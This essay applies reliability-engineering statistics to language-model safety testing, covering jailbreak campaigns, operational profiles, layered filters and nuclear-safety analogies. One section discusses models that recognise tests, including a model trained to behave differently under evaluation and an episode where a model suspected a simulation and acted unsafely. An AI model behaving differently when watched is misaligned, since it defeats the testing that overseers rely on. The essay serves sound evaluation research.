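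The $14,200 figure comes from the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the success rate is at most about three in 1,000, so a random search would need at least 330 attempts on average. Timm and colleagues write that an attacker "will have to spend at least" this much, but the bound applies to average spending. If three attacks in 1,000 worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one in the first 100 attempts, for less than a third of the price.

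Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same $14,200 figure in biology, where the random search also found nothing. The figure reflects the size of the test, so it can't show which of the models that withstood the search is strongest.

The bound also covers only new combinations of the toolkit's 67 building blocks, much as Böhme's estimates cover only the inputs that AFL can generate. Every attack used one of 23 core strategies, and all of them failed. Even if those 23 were a random sample of the ideas available to attackers, up to 12% of other ideas could still work.

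The automated judge adds some uncertainty because it missed 23.6% of the successful attacks that people identified in a validation sample. At that rate, an attack that worked on 95% of requests would appear to work on about 73%, just below the threshold for a universal jailbreak. In biology the judge missed a third, so even an attack that always worked would appear to fall below it. The miss rate must vary between attacks, because the same judge recorded ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3. All the successes in the validation sample came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so nobody knows how many the judge would miss on the two models on which the campaign found no universal jailbreak.

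However, AISI's red-teamers tested one of those models, Fable 5, adaptively, and by June they had got it to answer single hacking questions after only a few hours' work. They used a different criterion from FAR.AI's, and Anthropic may have changed the safeguards before the July test. But a reader who saw only the $14,200 figure could easily have concluded that a few hours of expert work would not be enough.

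## From test inputs to deployed use

The chatbot's developer assumed that the 10 million daily requests would be "comparable" to the 3,000 test prompts. Without that assumption, the bound of one failure in 1,002 applies only to new prompts of the same kind as the test prompts, which few users will send.

### The operational profile

To check the assumption, the developer needs the chatbot's operational profile. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes such a profile as "a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". Musa (1999) gives part of the profile of a telephone service, in which answered voice calls with no pager involved make up 18% of operations, unanswered ones 17%, and fax calls 15%. The chatbot's profile would give the frequency of each topic, language and conversation length.

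Let *P* be the operational profile and *Q* the distribution of test inputs, with *f*(*x*) again the chance that input *x* produces a failure. The failure rates in testing and in use are

*p*_Q = Σ *Q*(*x*) *f*(*x*) and *p*_P = Σ *P*(*x*) *f*(*x*)

A clean result gives an upper bound on *p*_Q. The developer wants one on *p*_P, the probability of failure on demand.

Kaur points out that the first bound implies nothing about the second unless something links *P* to *Q*. Suppose the chatbot fails on every request in Welsh and on no others. If the suite contains no Welsh, *p*_Q is zero and the chatbot will pass however many trials the developer runs, even if all its users write in Welsh and *p*_P is therefore 100%.

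### How far a bound can stretch

The simplest link is a limit on how much more common any input is in use than in the test. Suppose no input is more than *w* times as likely under *P* as under *Q*, so that *P*(*x*) ≤ *wQ*(*x*) for every *x*. Multiplying both sides by *f*(*x*) and adding up gives

*p*_P = Σ *P*(*x*) *f*(*x*) ≤ *w* Σ *Q*(*x*) *f*(*x*) = *w* × *p*_Q

The upper bound for deployment is therefore at most *w* times the upper bound from the test.

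Suppose the chatbot's suite is mostly in English but its users are more varied:

| Language | Share of tests | Share of requests | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 90% | 70% | 0.78 |
| All others | 10% | 30% | 3 |

Here *w* is 3, so the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, or from about 10,000 failures a day to about 30,000. The 3,000 trials give the same bound as 1,000 representative ones, because the developer has only 300 tests outside English to cover 30% of the traffic.

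If a category has no tests, *w* is infinite. Suppose 2% of requests include an image, and the suite has no images but represents all other requests perfectly. The chatbot might fail on every request with an image, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 2.1%, or 210,000 failures a day. Running ten times as many text-only trials would lower the bound only to 2.01%.

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) derives the same factor for nuclear protection systems, where each category is a type of plant incident. In its example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five categories, one of which has only six tests. If that category grows from 0.2% of demands to 10.2%, *w* is 51. The exact bound rises less, by a factor of 40, from 0.1% to 4%.

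They recommend extra tests for rare categories. With another 300 tests in the smallest category, a ten-point rise in any category's share of use would loosen the bound by a factor of at most about 2.3. With 300 more in each of the five categories, the original bound would still hold after any such rise. A developer who knows only that no category exceeds 10% of use needs about 300 clean tests in each to support a bound of one in 1,000. That means 3,000 tests for ten equally common categories, but 300,000 for 1,000 categories.

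These calculations assume that the tests within a category are a fair sample of what users send in that category. This assumption is risky but hard to avoid, because the suite will lack almost every exact sentence users type, so *w* would be infinite if it were computed for exact sentences. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* found that rewording a request, with no attempt at a jailbreak, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Most of the variation that matters may therefore be within a category such as "questions about chemistry".

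When attackers choose their inputs, *w* changes. For example, if posting a jailbreak online raises its frequency from one request in a billion to one in 1,000, its share of the traffic grows a millionfold.

### Testing dangerous inputs more often

A developer may want the test to differ from ordinary use, because a representative sample would contain very few dangerous requests. Importance sampling allows this. The tester draws inputs from *Q* and gives each failure a weight that corrects for the oversampling:

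estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) × the sum of *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) over all failed trials

Suppose one request in 1,000 concerns weapons, and the developer devotes half of the 3,000 trials to such requests. Three of those trials fail.

| Topic | Share of use | Share of tests | Weight | Trials | Failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weapons | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 1,500 | 3 |
| Everything else | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 1,500 | 0 |

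The estimate is 3 × 0.002/3,000, or two failures per million requests, which is 20 a day. At that rate, 3,000 trials drawn from ordinary use would have a 99.4% chance of producing no failures.

If none of the weapons trials had failed either, the estimate and its usual standard error would both be zero, but the upper bound would be about 0.2%, or 20,000 failures a day. That is twice the bound from a representative test, because only 1,500 trials now cover 99.9% of use. If the developer could show by other means that only weapons requests can cause this failure, the bound would drop to two in a million, or 20 a day. The thousandfold improvement comes from that assumption, which the clean trials do not support.

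Importance sampling works best when failures are concentrated and the tester knows where. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to search for these concentrations in school maths problems whose names and numbers can be changed. The algorithm starts by sampling every value with equal probability, then favours the values that led to wrong answers. In one problem about juggling balls, about 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for an equally precise estimate.

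However, if a round of sampling finds no failures, the algorithm has no information about where to sample next. Kim and colleagues also left out problems on which a model failed too rarely for a reliable estimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with searches for inputs that trigger a particular output. For the rarest outputs, these searches often find no such input and return an estimate of zero.

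A search can also find many failures and still miss the ones that matter. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the sampling distribution gives too little probability to failures that occur in use, a few very large weights can ruin the estimate. Kim and colleagues guard against this by mixing in some of the original distribution. If a tenth of the tests come directly from the operational profile, no weight can exceed 10, and neither can *w*. But Zhao notes that if the suite leaves out part of the profile, no weighting can replace the missing observations.

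### Benchmark prompts and real requests

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Measured by shared words, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to real queries. A measure based on a neural network's representation of meaning gave nearly the same figures, 0.19 and 0.055.

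This confirms that the benchmarks don't represent everyday use, as expected for collections of harmful requests. It doesn't determine *w*, because two sets of prompts can have low average similarity whether or not the test covers every dangerous kind of request.

The comparison also doesn't measure how close the benchmarks are to real attacks. Kaur stresses that the 9,089 queries come from ordinary use, so an adversarial benchmark could be far from them and still close to what attackers send. Checking this would take a large collection of real attack traffic, and Kaur knows of no public one. Companies that run chatbots presumably have such records. Kaur considers building a shared collection a higher priority than enlarging the benchmarks.

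### When the profile is uncertain

Even a developer with good records can only estimate next month's profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, divide use into domains, such as coding and law, and those into subdomains, such as Python and C++. If subdomain *j* of domain *i* has success probability θ_ij, the success probabilities for the domain and for the whole model are

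*p*_i = Σ Ω_ij θ_ij and *p*_L = Σ *W*_i *p*_i

The weights Ω and *W* are the operational profile. An assessor can enter them as fixed numbers if the pattern of use is known, or enter a probability distribution for each weight if it isn't. The model also accepts a range of priors for the success probabilities and computes the highest and lowest results, which the researchers call an envelope.

A model's success rate in deployment can depend more on the mix of tasks it receives than on its score on any one test. Zhao reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another in this framework's evaluation. If 80% of its deployed tasks resembled the easier test and 20% resembled the harder one, it would succeed on about 84% of them. If those shares were reversed, it would succeed on about 62%.

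Subdomains within a domain share a prior, so good results in Python raise the estimate for C++. This makes it possible to produce an estimate for a subdomain with few tests, where the limit based on *w* would be very loose. But that estimate depends on the assumption that the subdomains are alike, which a jailbreak that works in only one language would violate. The framework also assumes that tasks are independent and that each starts in a fresh session.

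Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, extend the method to systems in which several models work together. They also give a way to estimate the profile from a log of past use. If *m* of the *M* requests in the log belong to a category, its expected share lies between

*m*/(*M* + *s*) and (*m* + *s*)/(*M* + *s*)

where *s* sets how much weight the prior gets. With *s* = 2, a category that never appears in a log of 998 requests gets a share between 0 and 0.2%. At 10 million requests a day, that is up to 20,000 requests that the log gives no sign of.

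The researchers tried the framework on a system in which three models read the official hazard statements for a chemical and vote on the answer. With a profile of 20% simple cases and 80% harder ones, the estimated failure rate was between 3.6% and 6.2%. Letting the share of simple cases vary from 5% to 35% widened the range to between 2.9% and 6.7%. Uncertainty about the models therefore mattered more than uncertainty about use. This was only a demonstration: it covered nine chemicals, and the researchers chose the profile instead of estimating it from a log.

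### Certificates for conversations

Users talk to chatbots over many turns, which a profile of single prompts leaves out. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) treat the whole conversation as one trial. They define a probability distribution over sequences of questions, draw 50 conversations from it, and have GPT-4o judge whether any answer reveals the harmful information. They then use the Clopper-Pearson method to compute what they call a certificate, a 95% confidence interval for the chance that a new conversation from the same distribution would reveal that information.

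The table gives median intervals across their hacking scenarios. In the random distribution, some questions also carried a jailbreak.

| Model | Random questions | Related questions | Questions that adapt to refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 22.9–50.8% | 31.8–60.7% |
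| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% |

Fifty conversations without a failure give an interval of 0–7.1% for the failure rate, so even the best result here is consistent with a rate as high as one harmful conversation in 14. The distribution of questions also makes a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b did worst when the questions adapted to refusals, while DeepSeek-R1 did worst with random questions.

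Each certificate is valid for its stated distribution if the judge is right. But language models wrote the questions, and nobody knows how often real users have similar conversations. The adaptive distribution follows one fixed rule for reacting to refusals, so its interval doesn't apply to an attacker with a better strategy. A developer who wants a certificate for deployment could draw the conversations from usage records instead, and the same mathematics would apply.

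### What survives a change to the system

A test result applies to one configuration. For a language model service, Zhao defines the configuration to include the weights, system prompt, sampling settings, retrieved documents, filters, caching and routing. Small changes can matter. The same Fable 5.1 weights failed about eleven times as often through the bare API as on Anthropic's website.

Old evidence carries over to the extent that the developer can show what the change leaves alone. Suppose a new version can behave differently on at most a share *d* of requests. Then

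new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + *d*

If the chatbot gains a calendar tool that affects 1% of requests, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. After 300 clean trials on calendar requests, the tool adds at most about 0.01%, which brings the bound to 0.11%. This total combines two 95% bounds, so it holds with at least 90% confidence. The developer doesn't have to repeat the earlier 3,000 trials.

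With language models, it is often hard to show that *d* is small. If the calendar tool's description goes into the prompt for every request, the tool could affect every answer, so *d* is 100%. *d* is also 100% when the model gets new weights.

| What changes | What carries over | What needs new trials |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of requests | Results for each category, with new weights | Categories with few or no tests |
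| The judge | Saved responses, which the new judge can score | Adaptive campaigns that relied on the old judge |
| A new filter that only blocks answers | The old bound, for the same inputs | Attackers who learn from what the filter blocks |
| A tool that only some requests can reach | The bound for all other requests | Requests that reach the tool |
| The system prompt or sampling settings | At most, a prior belief | The whole suite |
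| The model's weights | At most, a prior belief | The whole suite |

Fixing a failure also changes the system. Bishop and Povyakalo explain that in nuclear protection, engineers who see a failure have to correct the software and test it again from scratch. If the chatbot fails on its 2,000th trial and the developer retrains it before running the last 1,000, only those 1,000 count towards the new version's bound. The developer also needs fresh prompts, because a model trained on the old ones may pass them all without improving on anything else.

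Some changes happen without the developer's knowledge, for instance when a company builds its chatbot on a model that another company updates. Zhao cites a study that found ChatGPT's behaviour differed substantially between versions only months apart. Zhao therefore recommends giving every reliability claim a version, a review date and a list of changes that trigger an earlier review, with lighter monitoring between full tests.

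### Models that recognise a test

The configuration can stay the same and the model may still behave differently in deployment, if it can tell when someone is testing it. In the worst case, the model never fails when it recognises a test and otherwise behaves as it would with real users. If it recognises a share *r* of the test prompts, and the rest are typical, the upper bound becomes about

3/[(1 − *r*)*n*]

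If a chatbot recognised 90% of its 3,000 prompts as tests, only 300 trials would be informative, and the upper bound on its failure rate would be 1%. If it recognised all of them, a result with no failures would give no bound.

Leading models are good at telling tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 12 models on 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. It scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. The real transcripts came from public sources, which may not resemble any company's actual traffic.

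A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested otherwise, or may not act on the suspicion. *SayDo*, a November 2026 benchmark of models that control robots, checked the models' visible reasoning on hazardous tasks for suspicion of a test. This suspicion appeared in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of longer ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the others. If it suspected a test in a fifth of test episodes and never in deployment, testers would measure an unsafe rate of 36% instead of 39%.

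That would be a small error, and suspicion may not have caused the difference, because the episodes that aroused it may have differed in other ways. *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes overall. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation where refusing might be the correct answer, then decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and did so.

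Other evidence is also mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. Their experiment shows that a model can behave differently when tested, but they deliberately trained it to do so. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers eight experiments on 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

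A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so its visible reasoning can't settle whether it did. At least one outside evaluator has declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

Making tests look more like real use should help. Li and colleagues discuss one method, in which testers take a real conversation, remove the last answer and have the new model write its own. The results still carry traces of the model that wrote the original. Even after the researchers replaced the last nine messages, conversations that began with Claude looked more like real use to the judging models than those that began with GPT or Gemini. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the same family of models as the one under test. A developer with an earlier version in service already has such conversations, although they cover only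 what users chose to send to that version.

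## How reliability engineering sizes a test and adds other evidence

Safety engineers usually work out the highest failure probability they can accept and then size the test from it, whereas the chatbot's developer wrote 3,000 prompts first and only afterwards asked what they could prove. To get that probability, the engineers divide the number of accidents that people would tolerate by the number of times the system will have to act. If a reactor needs an emergency shutdown about once a year, and its owner can tolerate one failed shutdown in 10,000 years, the shutdown system may fail on at most one demand in 10,000.

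### Integrity levels and the Sizewell B targets

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). It has one scale for systems that have to act at most once a year and another for those that act more often or run all the time. The table adds the amount of failure-free testing needed to show with 95% confidence that a system is below the upper end of each level's range.

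| Level | Failures per demand (rare demands) | Clean trials | Failures per hour (frequent demands) | Clean running time |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

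The chatbot acts 10 million times a day, so the standard's hourly scale applies. On that scale, the upper bound from its 3,000 clean trials still allows about 416 failures an hour, while even SIL 1 allows at most one in 100,000 hours. The same trials would look like a SIL 3 result on the per-demand scale, which is meant for systems that act rarely. The standard also sets requirements for how engineers specify, write and check software, so a test result alone wouldn't earn a level.

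The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has two protection systems. A parliamentary answer in Hansard (1989) describes a computer-based primary system to protect against all faults and a non-computerised secondary system to protect against the more likely ones. The target for the primary system was at most one failure in 1,000 demands, and the figure usually given for the secondary system is one in 10,000.

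Littlewood and Wright describe a test of reactor software with the same target of one in 1,000. They explain that the target could be fairly modest because there were other lines of defence, above all a simple secondary system without software. The utility offered the regulator 5,000 simulated demands without a failure, slightly more than the 4,603 needed for 99% confidence. If a real demand occurs about once a year, that test represents 5,000 years of operation, compared with 26 seconds for the chatbot's test.

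### Plans that allow a few failures

A test that allows no failures is the shortest that can support a given bound, but it often rejects good systems. A developer can allow up to *r* failures by running more trials. The plan needs the smallest *n* for which a system at the unacceptable rate *p* would pass at most 5% of the time:

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ 0.05, summed over *j* = 0 to *r*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* of the *n* trials fail. For an unacceptable rate of one in 1,000, the plans are as follows.

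| Failures allowed | Trials | Passes at 1 in 1,000 | Passes at 1 in 2,000 | Passes at 1 in 10,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2,995 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 5% | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 5% | 39% | 97% |

All three plans protect users equally well against a system that fails once in 1,000 trials. The longer plans also protect developers by making a good system less likely to fail the test by chance.

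The developer has to choose the plan before the test starts. Suppose a developer begins with the first plan, switches to the second after one failure, and to the third after a second failure. A chatbot that fails once in 1,000 requests then has about a 9% chance of passing instead of 5%.

### Why a fix doesn't restore the old confidence

Regulators of safety-critical software seldom accept a known fault, however good the statistics are. When a test reveals one, the engineers have to correct it and test again. One proposal in the reactor case was to treat the corrected software as new and repeat the original test. Littlewood and Wright show that this can be too lenient because it ignores the failure, even though it also gives no credit for the demands the software handled before failing.

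Their alternative uses the whole test record, including any failures. With a uniform prior, 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 demands takes 4,602 demands in total if none fails, 6,635 if one fails and 8,402 if two fail. Software that fails on its 1,000th demand therefore needs 5,635 more demands without failure, and software that fails on its first needs 6,634. After one failure, the additional test is shorter than the original 4,602-demand test only if the failure came after demand 2,033.

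An example with invented numbers shows why passing on a second attempt is weaker evidence than passing on the first. Suppose half of all chatbots fail once in 10,000 requests and the other half once in 1,000. A chatbot that passes 3,000 trials on its first attempt has a 94% chance of belonging to the better half. If it fails, gets a fix that barely changes its overall failure rate, and then passes 3,000 fresh trials, the chance is only 80%. Passing a rerun of the same 3,000 prompts would be even weaker evidence, because the developer has already fixed the chatbot's response to the prompt it failed.

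Littlewood and Wright give no credit for the repair because nobody knows how much of the failure rate the fault caused. It may have been one of Adams's 5,000-year faults. They also admit that their calculation doesn't allow for a repair that makes the software worse. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the harm from a bad repair has no upper limit. The danger is greater with a language model, since retraining can change its answer to any request.

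A cautious developer can guard against both problems by requiring the corrected version to pass the full original test by itself and the combined record to reach the higher total. After a failure on demand 1,000, the corrected version needs 5,635 demands without a failure to reach the combined total. After a failure on demand 4,000, it would need only 2,635 to reach that total, but it still needs 4,602 to pass the original test.

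Littlewood and Wright themselves prefer a requirement about future performance, such as a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will all be clean. For software that runs continuously, the chance of no failure in the next *t*₀ hours, after *j* failures in *t* hours, is

[*t*/(*t* + *t*₀)]ʲ⁺¹

When the required chance is high, each failure increases the total testing required by roughly the length of the original test. In the version for separate demands, the total rises from 4,602 demands with no failures to 9,229 with one and 13,855 with two.

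The order of the trials matters too. For convenience, the reactor's engineers ran simulated demands in batches, one type of incident at a time. The first failure in that order might not have been the first in a random order, so the engineers had to finish the whole run before applying the rule. A developer who tests one category of harm after another has to do the same.

### How far testing alone can go

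Some reliability targets are far too strict to verify by testing. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the requirement that critical systems on civil aircraft cause fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An observer with no prior beliefs would need to see a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years of operation, before giving even odds to another billion.

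*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that may fail on at most one in a billion ten-hour missions. Its mean time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a single failure if they ran one copy of the system, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

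Testing self-driving cars raises the same problem at a less extreme failure rate. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock start from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

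Repairing faults during testing doesn't help enough. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, testing had taken 22 times the estimated mean time to failure by the 40th failure, and about 70 times the new, longer estimate by the 130th. The faults that cause frequent failures turn up first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves reliability less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the progress of six experimental programs to the reliability that aircraft need, and estimated that finding just the last bug that must be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

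They note one exception, a system that acts rarely in use but runs quickly in a test. If each trial takes a tenth of a second, a system that acts once a month could reach their target after an expected 16 days of testing. This difference helps with reactor protection but not with the chatbot, because the company that operates the chatbot runs thousands of copies at once, just as testers can. Ruling out an average of more than one chatbot failure a year would take about 11 billion clean trials, or three years of traffic.

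In *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, a 1998 report for Britain's Health and Safety Commission, Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield concluded that engineers can demonstrate only quite modest levels of software reliability, so the argument for a plant's safety shouldn't depend on higher levels.

### Evidence that a fault is absent

If the required failure rate is lower than testing can show, other evidence has to make up the difference. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use confidence that software has no dangerous faults to explain how regulators can approve an airliner after perhaps 1,000 test flights. Let *f* be the probability that its software has no such faults, and *q* the chance that faulty software fails on one flight. The chance of *n* flights without a failure is

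*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

Only the second term shrinks as the number of flights grows. If careful design and checking justify a 99% belief that the software is free of faults, the chance that it never fails is at least 99%, even over a lifetime of a hundred million flights.

Test flights then help with the case in which the software is faulty. Rushby and colleagues suggest that regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months of operation, when few aircraft are flying, rather than in the aircraft's whole life. If those months pass without a failure, that experience supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet.

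A chatbot's developer could also release the system in stages. If the developer believes with 90% probability that the system has no faults, a stage as long as all earlier experience has at least a 97% chance of producing no failures, even with the least favourable *q*. For a stage nine times as long, the chance is at least 93%. Each stage of the shorter kind doubles the total experience, so twelve of them would take it from 3,000 trials to more than 10 million requests.

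The hard part is justifying *f*, because hardly anyone could defend a high value for a language model's answers in general. But developers can sometimes rule out a narrower class of failure. A chatbot with no tool for sending email can't send any, whatever a user types. The code that withholds the tool is ordinary software, and may be short enough for people to check thoroughly or prove correct. Littlewood and Strigini caution that a proof can contain mistakes, and that it applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real one.

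A company's good record is limited evidence that its next model will be acceptable. If its last ten models were all acceptable and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will be acceptable is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%. Littlewood and Strigini think even this kind of estimate is probably optimistic, because a new product may differ from the old ones in some important way.

Restricting access reduces the number of dangerous demands without changing the failure rate. Suppose only verified customers may use a risky feature, and they send 20,000 requests a day. An upper bound of one in 1,002 on the failure rate then allows about 20 failures a day instead of 9,980. The developer also needs evidence of how well the restriction works, such as how often people get in with stolen accounts.

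### Layered defences and common causes

Developers often put a filter behind a model, hoping that one will catch what the other misses. Let *a*(*x*) be the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to request *x*, and *b*(*x*) the chance that the filter would let it through. If neither layer affects the other's result on a given request, both fail on it with probability *a*(*x*)*b*(*x*). Averaging over the operational profile *P* gives

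Σ *P*(*x*) *a*(*x*) *b*(*x*) = *p*_A × *p*_B + Cov(*a*, *b*)

where *p*_A and *p*_B are the two average failure rates. The covariance, Cov(*a*, *b*), is positive if requests that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other. The failure rates multiply only if it is zero, which means that the layers fail independently across the whole profile. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2014), in *A conservative bound for the probability of failure*, explain that claiming this essentially requires at least one layer to be equally reliable on every demand.

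Suppose the model and the filter each fail on one request in 1,000. The result depends on where those failures occur.

| Where the two layers fail | Both fail | Failures a day |
|---|---:|---:|
| Evenly across all requests | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Evenly within the same 1% of requests, and nowhere else | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| On exactly the same requests | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |

An attacker makes the second case much worse. Anyone who finds the weak 1% can send only requests of that kind, and one attempt in 100 will get past both layers.

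Multiplying the reliability targets for Sizewell B's two protection systems would give one failure in 10 million demands, but only if the systems fail independently. Without independence, the targets guarantee only that the pair is as good as the better system, at one failure in 10,000 demands. *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system* (Daly and Orme, 1992) reports that the reliability engineers could claim was limited by common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several components, rather than by random breakdowns. For a later reactor design, the UK EPR, the British regulator's close-out report (ONR) lists open issues that included showing that the non-computerised backup was diverse from the computer-based systems. The developer also had to justify the reliability figures for the systems, both separately and in combination.

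Bishop and colleagues offer a cautious way to estimate how often two layers fail together when engineers know how one of them performs on each class of demand. They assume that the other layer fails on the demands the first handles worst. Suppose encoded requests make up 0.05% of traffic, and the chatbot's filter misses half of the harmful answers to them and 0.1% of the harmful answers to other requests. The model fails on 0.1% of all requests. In the worst case, it fails on every encoded request, and the two layers together let through about 2,500 failures a day. Multiplying the two layers' average failure rates would give about 12.

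Engineers had proposed having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote, so that the majority would outvote any single mistake. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such versions fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs, and each version failed on an average of 0.07% of them. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions should have failed together on at most about 170 inputs, but they failed together on 1,255. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Some advocates of the method attacked the experiment, but Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed the result.

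Different teams writing the same program can make the same mistake, and some inputs are harder than others. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper to produce. Those versions aren't necessarily independent, though, because models with similar training may well share weaknesses.

Testing can't easily establish independence either. Butler and Finelli imagine program versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate over 300 times too low. It is safer to test the layers together as one system and claim only the bound this test supports.

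### Opponents and unsettled definitions of failure

Critics can object that these methods were developed for accidental failures, such as burst pipes, rather than for intelligent opponents who look for a system's weak points. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adapts ideas from aviation and nuclear power to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Its measures cover only natural variation and accidental faults, and it explicitly excludes adversarial attacks.

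When a system faces an opponent, testers should count a whole attack campaign as one trial. They can sample campaigns by attackers with a stated skill, access and budget, and apply the same test plans. But today's attackers aren't a random sample of next year's, so a bound from sampled campaigns needs an expiry date. A real attacker will also concentrate on the requests where every layer is weak, so testers can infer little about security from average failure rates for separate layers.

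Failure is also less clearly defined for agents. A protection system either shuts down the reactor or doesn't, but deleting a file may be what the user wanted, a minor slip or a disaster. Rabanser and colleagues have a language model check for violations of listed rules, and weight each violation from 0.25 to 1 by severity. Their safety score is one minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. An agent that does severe damage in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that breaks a minor rule in 4%. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averages can hide rare catastrophes.

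Zhao would settle the definition before testing. For a customer-support bot, the developer has to state when a conversation ends, whether handing it to a human is acceptable, and which outcomes fall under each severity grade. A serious failure might be disclosing private account details or falsely reporting that a dispute is resolved. Zhao leaves open whether independent assessors would apply such definitions consistently. A developer can check by having two teams score the same trials and, if they disagree, publish the bound from each team's scores.

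### Which evidence bears the weight

When several kinds of evidence support a conclusion, readers need to know which kinds the conclusion depends on. Littlewood and Strigini observe that most people who argue for very high reliability combine their evidence informally and often unconvincingly.

Suppose a company argues that its model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It cites an adversarial test that found no failures, the safeguards around the model, and the model's limited ability to do serious damage. An outside reviewer might agree with the conclusion but find the test too small and the evidence for the safeguards weak. The claim would then rest almost entirely on the model's limited ability to do serious damage.

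Safeguards may carry over to the next model, but limited capability won't if that model is more capable. An argument that rests mainly on limited capability has to be made again for each release, even if the new model passes every test the old one passed.

### A worked test plan

Suppose the example chatbot gets a tool that changes customers' account details. A failure is any change the customer didn't ask for. Staff can reverse these changes, so the company decides it can tolerate ten a day. That is one in a million requests, so a test on ordinary traffic would need about three million trials without a failure.

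However, ordinary code makes the tool available only after a customer has logged in and opened the account page. Usage records show that one request in 1,000, or 10,000 a day, meets this condition. Engineers from another team check the code and try to reach the tool by other routes. If they are right that no other request can reach it, the tolerable failure rate is ten in 10,000, or one in 1,000. The restriction makes the necessary test a thousand times smaller, so the safety claim depends heavily on the evidence that the restriction works.

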